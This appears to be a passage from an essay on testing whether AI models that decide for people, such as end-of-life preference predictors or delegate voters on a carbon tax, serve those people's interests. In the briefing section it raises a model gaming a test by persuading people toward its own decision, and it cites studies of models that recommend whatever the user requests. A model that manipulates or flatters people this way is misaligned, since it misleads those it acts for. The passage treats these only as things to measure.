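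The records can also be ambiguous. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this to both cultural differences and historical mistrust. A missing order, like the woman's "oppose", may or may not reflect what the person values.

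Nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction was right. Patients who recover may have been changed by the illness, and those who die because doctors withheld treatment can't be asked. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing capacity. This is sensible, but it compares the predictor with people's answers about an imaginary coma, so it still tests only whether the predictor matches survey answers. The woman in the carbon-tax case is awake and can learn about the tax, so researchers can test more than whether a model matches her survey answers.

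### Asking again after balanced information

One test is to have the model decide for a person, then give that person balanced information and ask what they want. If their answer matches the model's decision, the model has anticipated what they think once they know more. This is probably the best test available for somebody who is missing a single fact.

This test can mislead if the person's answer would have changed anyway. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to predict. A control group, like the one in a deliberative poll, would show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

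The briefing could also bias the test, especially if the model writes it, because a model could pass easily by persuading people to want what it has already decided. *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that compares the two kinds of advice among people with advanced cancer in an emergency department. The same design could show whether people's informed answers depend on who wrote the briefing. If they do, a match with one set of answers is weaker evidence that the model serves those people's interests.

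### Asking whether they agree with the reasons

Researchers could instead show people what the model decided and why, then ask whether they endorse it. This comes close to meeting Hanna Pitkin's requirement that representatives justify themselves to the people they represent. It can also reveal mistakes that no briefing would, such as when a model votes correctly but misunderstands what the person cares about.

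A good explanation can change the opinion used to check it. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) observed this in *AI and My Values*. They recruited 20 people, mostly in their twenties, through their own networks and had them chat with a friendly bot for about a month. Participants also filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. A model then answered the same questionnaire for each of them, using only the chats.

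The model matched the person's answer exactly 30 per cent of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64 per cent of the time. Shown two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 participants preferred the one based on their own answers and 5 preferred the model's. If they had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4 per cent of the time. So people could usually tell which chart described them better, at least before they read the model's reasons.

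Other cases are less clear. One man had rated the importance of his country being secure and stable as 5 out of 6. The model gave him a 2 because the subject had never come up. When he read this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, but the model had no evidence beyond his silence. Others realised they had misread a question, which is a good reason to change an answer. Some weren't persuaded, including a man whose cheap kebab lunch the model had treated as evidence that he didn't care about wealth.

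Yun and colleagues treat their results as evidence of how people perceive the model, not of whether it is right. They warn that an AI "can perfectly mirror your values while still acting against your interests".

Another part of their study suggests a better design. Participants rated how much written answers sounded like them, on a scale from 0 to 100, without knowing where the answers came from. Answers based on their chats scored 77. Answers based on random values still scored 51, partly because they were agreeable and vague, and answers based on the opposite of the person's values scored 35. An endorsement rate should therefore be compared with a baseline, such as the rate for answers based on random values.

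For the carbon tax, researchers could show half the participants a vote for the tax and half a vote against it, each with equally well-written reasons, and tell them afterwards which vote the model had really chosen. Suppose 80 per cent of those shown the model's real choice endorse it, and 70 per cent of those shown the opposite vote endorse that. The direction of the vote would then account for only about 10 of the 80 percentage points.

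### Counting corrections

A system in everyday use can record how often people correct or withdraw the decisions it makes for them. This measures how people respond to real decisions, and they don't need to be briefed first. If they examine the decisions carefully and leave them unchanged, the model is probably doing roughly what they want.

But people often don't check what a model shows them or writes for them. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* points out that users habitually click through digital terms and conditions, and may do the same when a language model takes them through medical consent. On the Habermolt debating site, only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion their agent wrote.

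A way around this is to plant some errors and see how many people notice. With participants' consent, researchers could reverse the model's position in a few drafts and restore it before anything goes out. Then

share of people with a real error ≈ share who make a correction / share of planted errors that people catch

If Habermolt's users caught 20 per cent of planted errors (an invented figure), the 9 per cent who made a revision would imply that about 44 per cent had something to correct. This assumes that real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones. Subtle misstatements are probably harder to notice, which would make the true figure higher.

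The timing of a prediction also matters. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that a predictor could fill in a patient's advance directive while the patient is still well enough to edit it. The patient would then have a strong reason to read it and could still object.

Some corrections also make things worse. Suppose a model votes for the tax because of the refund, and the woman withdraws the vote without having heard of the refund. The system would record a failure, but it would record none for a delegate that had copied her first answer.

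### Following people's lives

None of these tests shows that using the model leaves people better off. To find out, researchers would randomly assign some people to use the model and others to use a different one or none, then follow both groups for months. A lasting difference in health, money or satisfaction would be good evidence that the model caused it. This test works even if people don't understand the model or agree with it.

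Choosing what to measure still means taking a side in the dispute over what a person's interests are. Measuring life satisfaction fits a mental-state theory, and measuring health fits an objective-list theory. Neither measure is safe alone, since the widows of Singur would have reported that they were fine. A measure of money would miss any principled objection to the tax.

Small effects also require large trials. A common rule of thumb is

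people needed in each group ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.1, which would be worthwhile across millions of users, takes about 1,600 people in each group.

Votes are especially hard to test in a trial. The carbon tax will pass or fail however the model votes on one woman's behalf, so her vote has almost no effect on her life that a trial could detect. A trial also can't show what would happen if half the electorate used the same model. Trials work better for testing advice. If people had to claim the refund, for example, researchers could count how many in each group received it.

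In medicine, the effects on the patient's family matter too. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested comparing how relatives fare when they make the decision and when clinicians rely on a predictor of the patient's preferences, because it wasn't known whether deciding is mostly a comfort or a burden. Relatives may not want to give up the decision. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they decide by the patient's best interests.

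### A small test on the carbon tax

Researchers could run a fairly cheap version of the first test on the carbon tax. They interview several hundred people about their answer and their reasons, and a model reads the interviews and votes on each person's behalf. Someone else then gives the participants a balanced briefing that mentions the refund, and they answer again. The researchers also have the model answer without any interview, which shows its default stance. Suppose that default is "support". The table shows how the model would vote if it only copied people, only judged well, or only followed its default.

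| First answer → informed answer | Copying | Good judgment | Default stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose → oppose | Oppose | Oppose | Support |
| Oppose → support | Oppose | Support | Support |
| Support → oppose | Support | Oppose | Support |
| Support → support | Support | Support | Support |

If cost is the woman's only objection, she belongs in the second row. A vote of "support" on her behalf could reflect good judgment or just the model's default. Some overlap like this is unavoidable with two options, because when someone changes sides, the default must match either their old answer or their new one. The delegate–trustee experiment had much the same problem, since the models' defaults nearly always agreed with the experts.

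Suppose the model votes "support" for 30 per cent of people in the first row, 60 per cent in the second, 70 per cent in the third and everyone in the fourth. Only the default produces "support" in the first row, so it accounts for 30 per cent of votes. Good judgment accounts for another 30 per cent (60 − 30) and copying for 40 per cent (70 − 30), assuming the mix is the same in every row. If the three shares didn't add up to 100, something else would be affecting the votes, such as a habit of saying "yes". Researchers can check for that habit by reversing the wording.

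Two recent medical studies use similar comparisons. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), a patient or the patient's adult child asks a model for advice and requests the better option, the worse option or neither. A model that recommends the requested option in both of the first two cases is copying the request. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) gives four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the same case with no stated preferences and with opposite ones, such as caring most about quality of life or about living longer. It also has the models report whether the patient's values influenced their recommendation, so a researcher can check those reports against how the recommendation actually changed, if at all.

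We can test the tax the same way by cutting the refund from $600 to $100, so that the woman would lose $300 a year. Her informed answer should change from "support" to "oppose" if she minds only the cost, but it should be "oppose" both times if she objects on principle. We then give the model an interview with a woman of each kind and have it vote for each of them on both versions of the law. A model that copies the women's survey answers will oppose the tax all four times. A model that follows its own view of the tax may change its vote when the refund shrinks, but it will change it for both women. A model that judges each woman's interests well will change its vote only for the woman who minds the cost.
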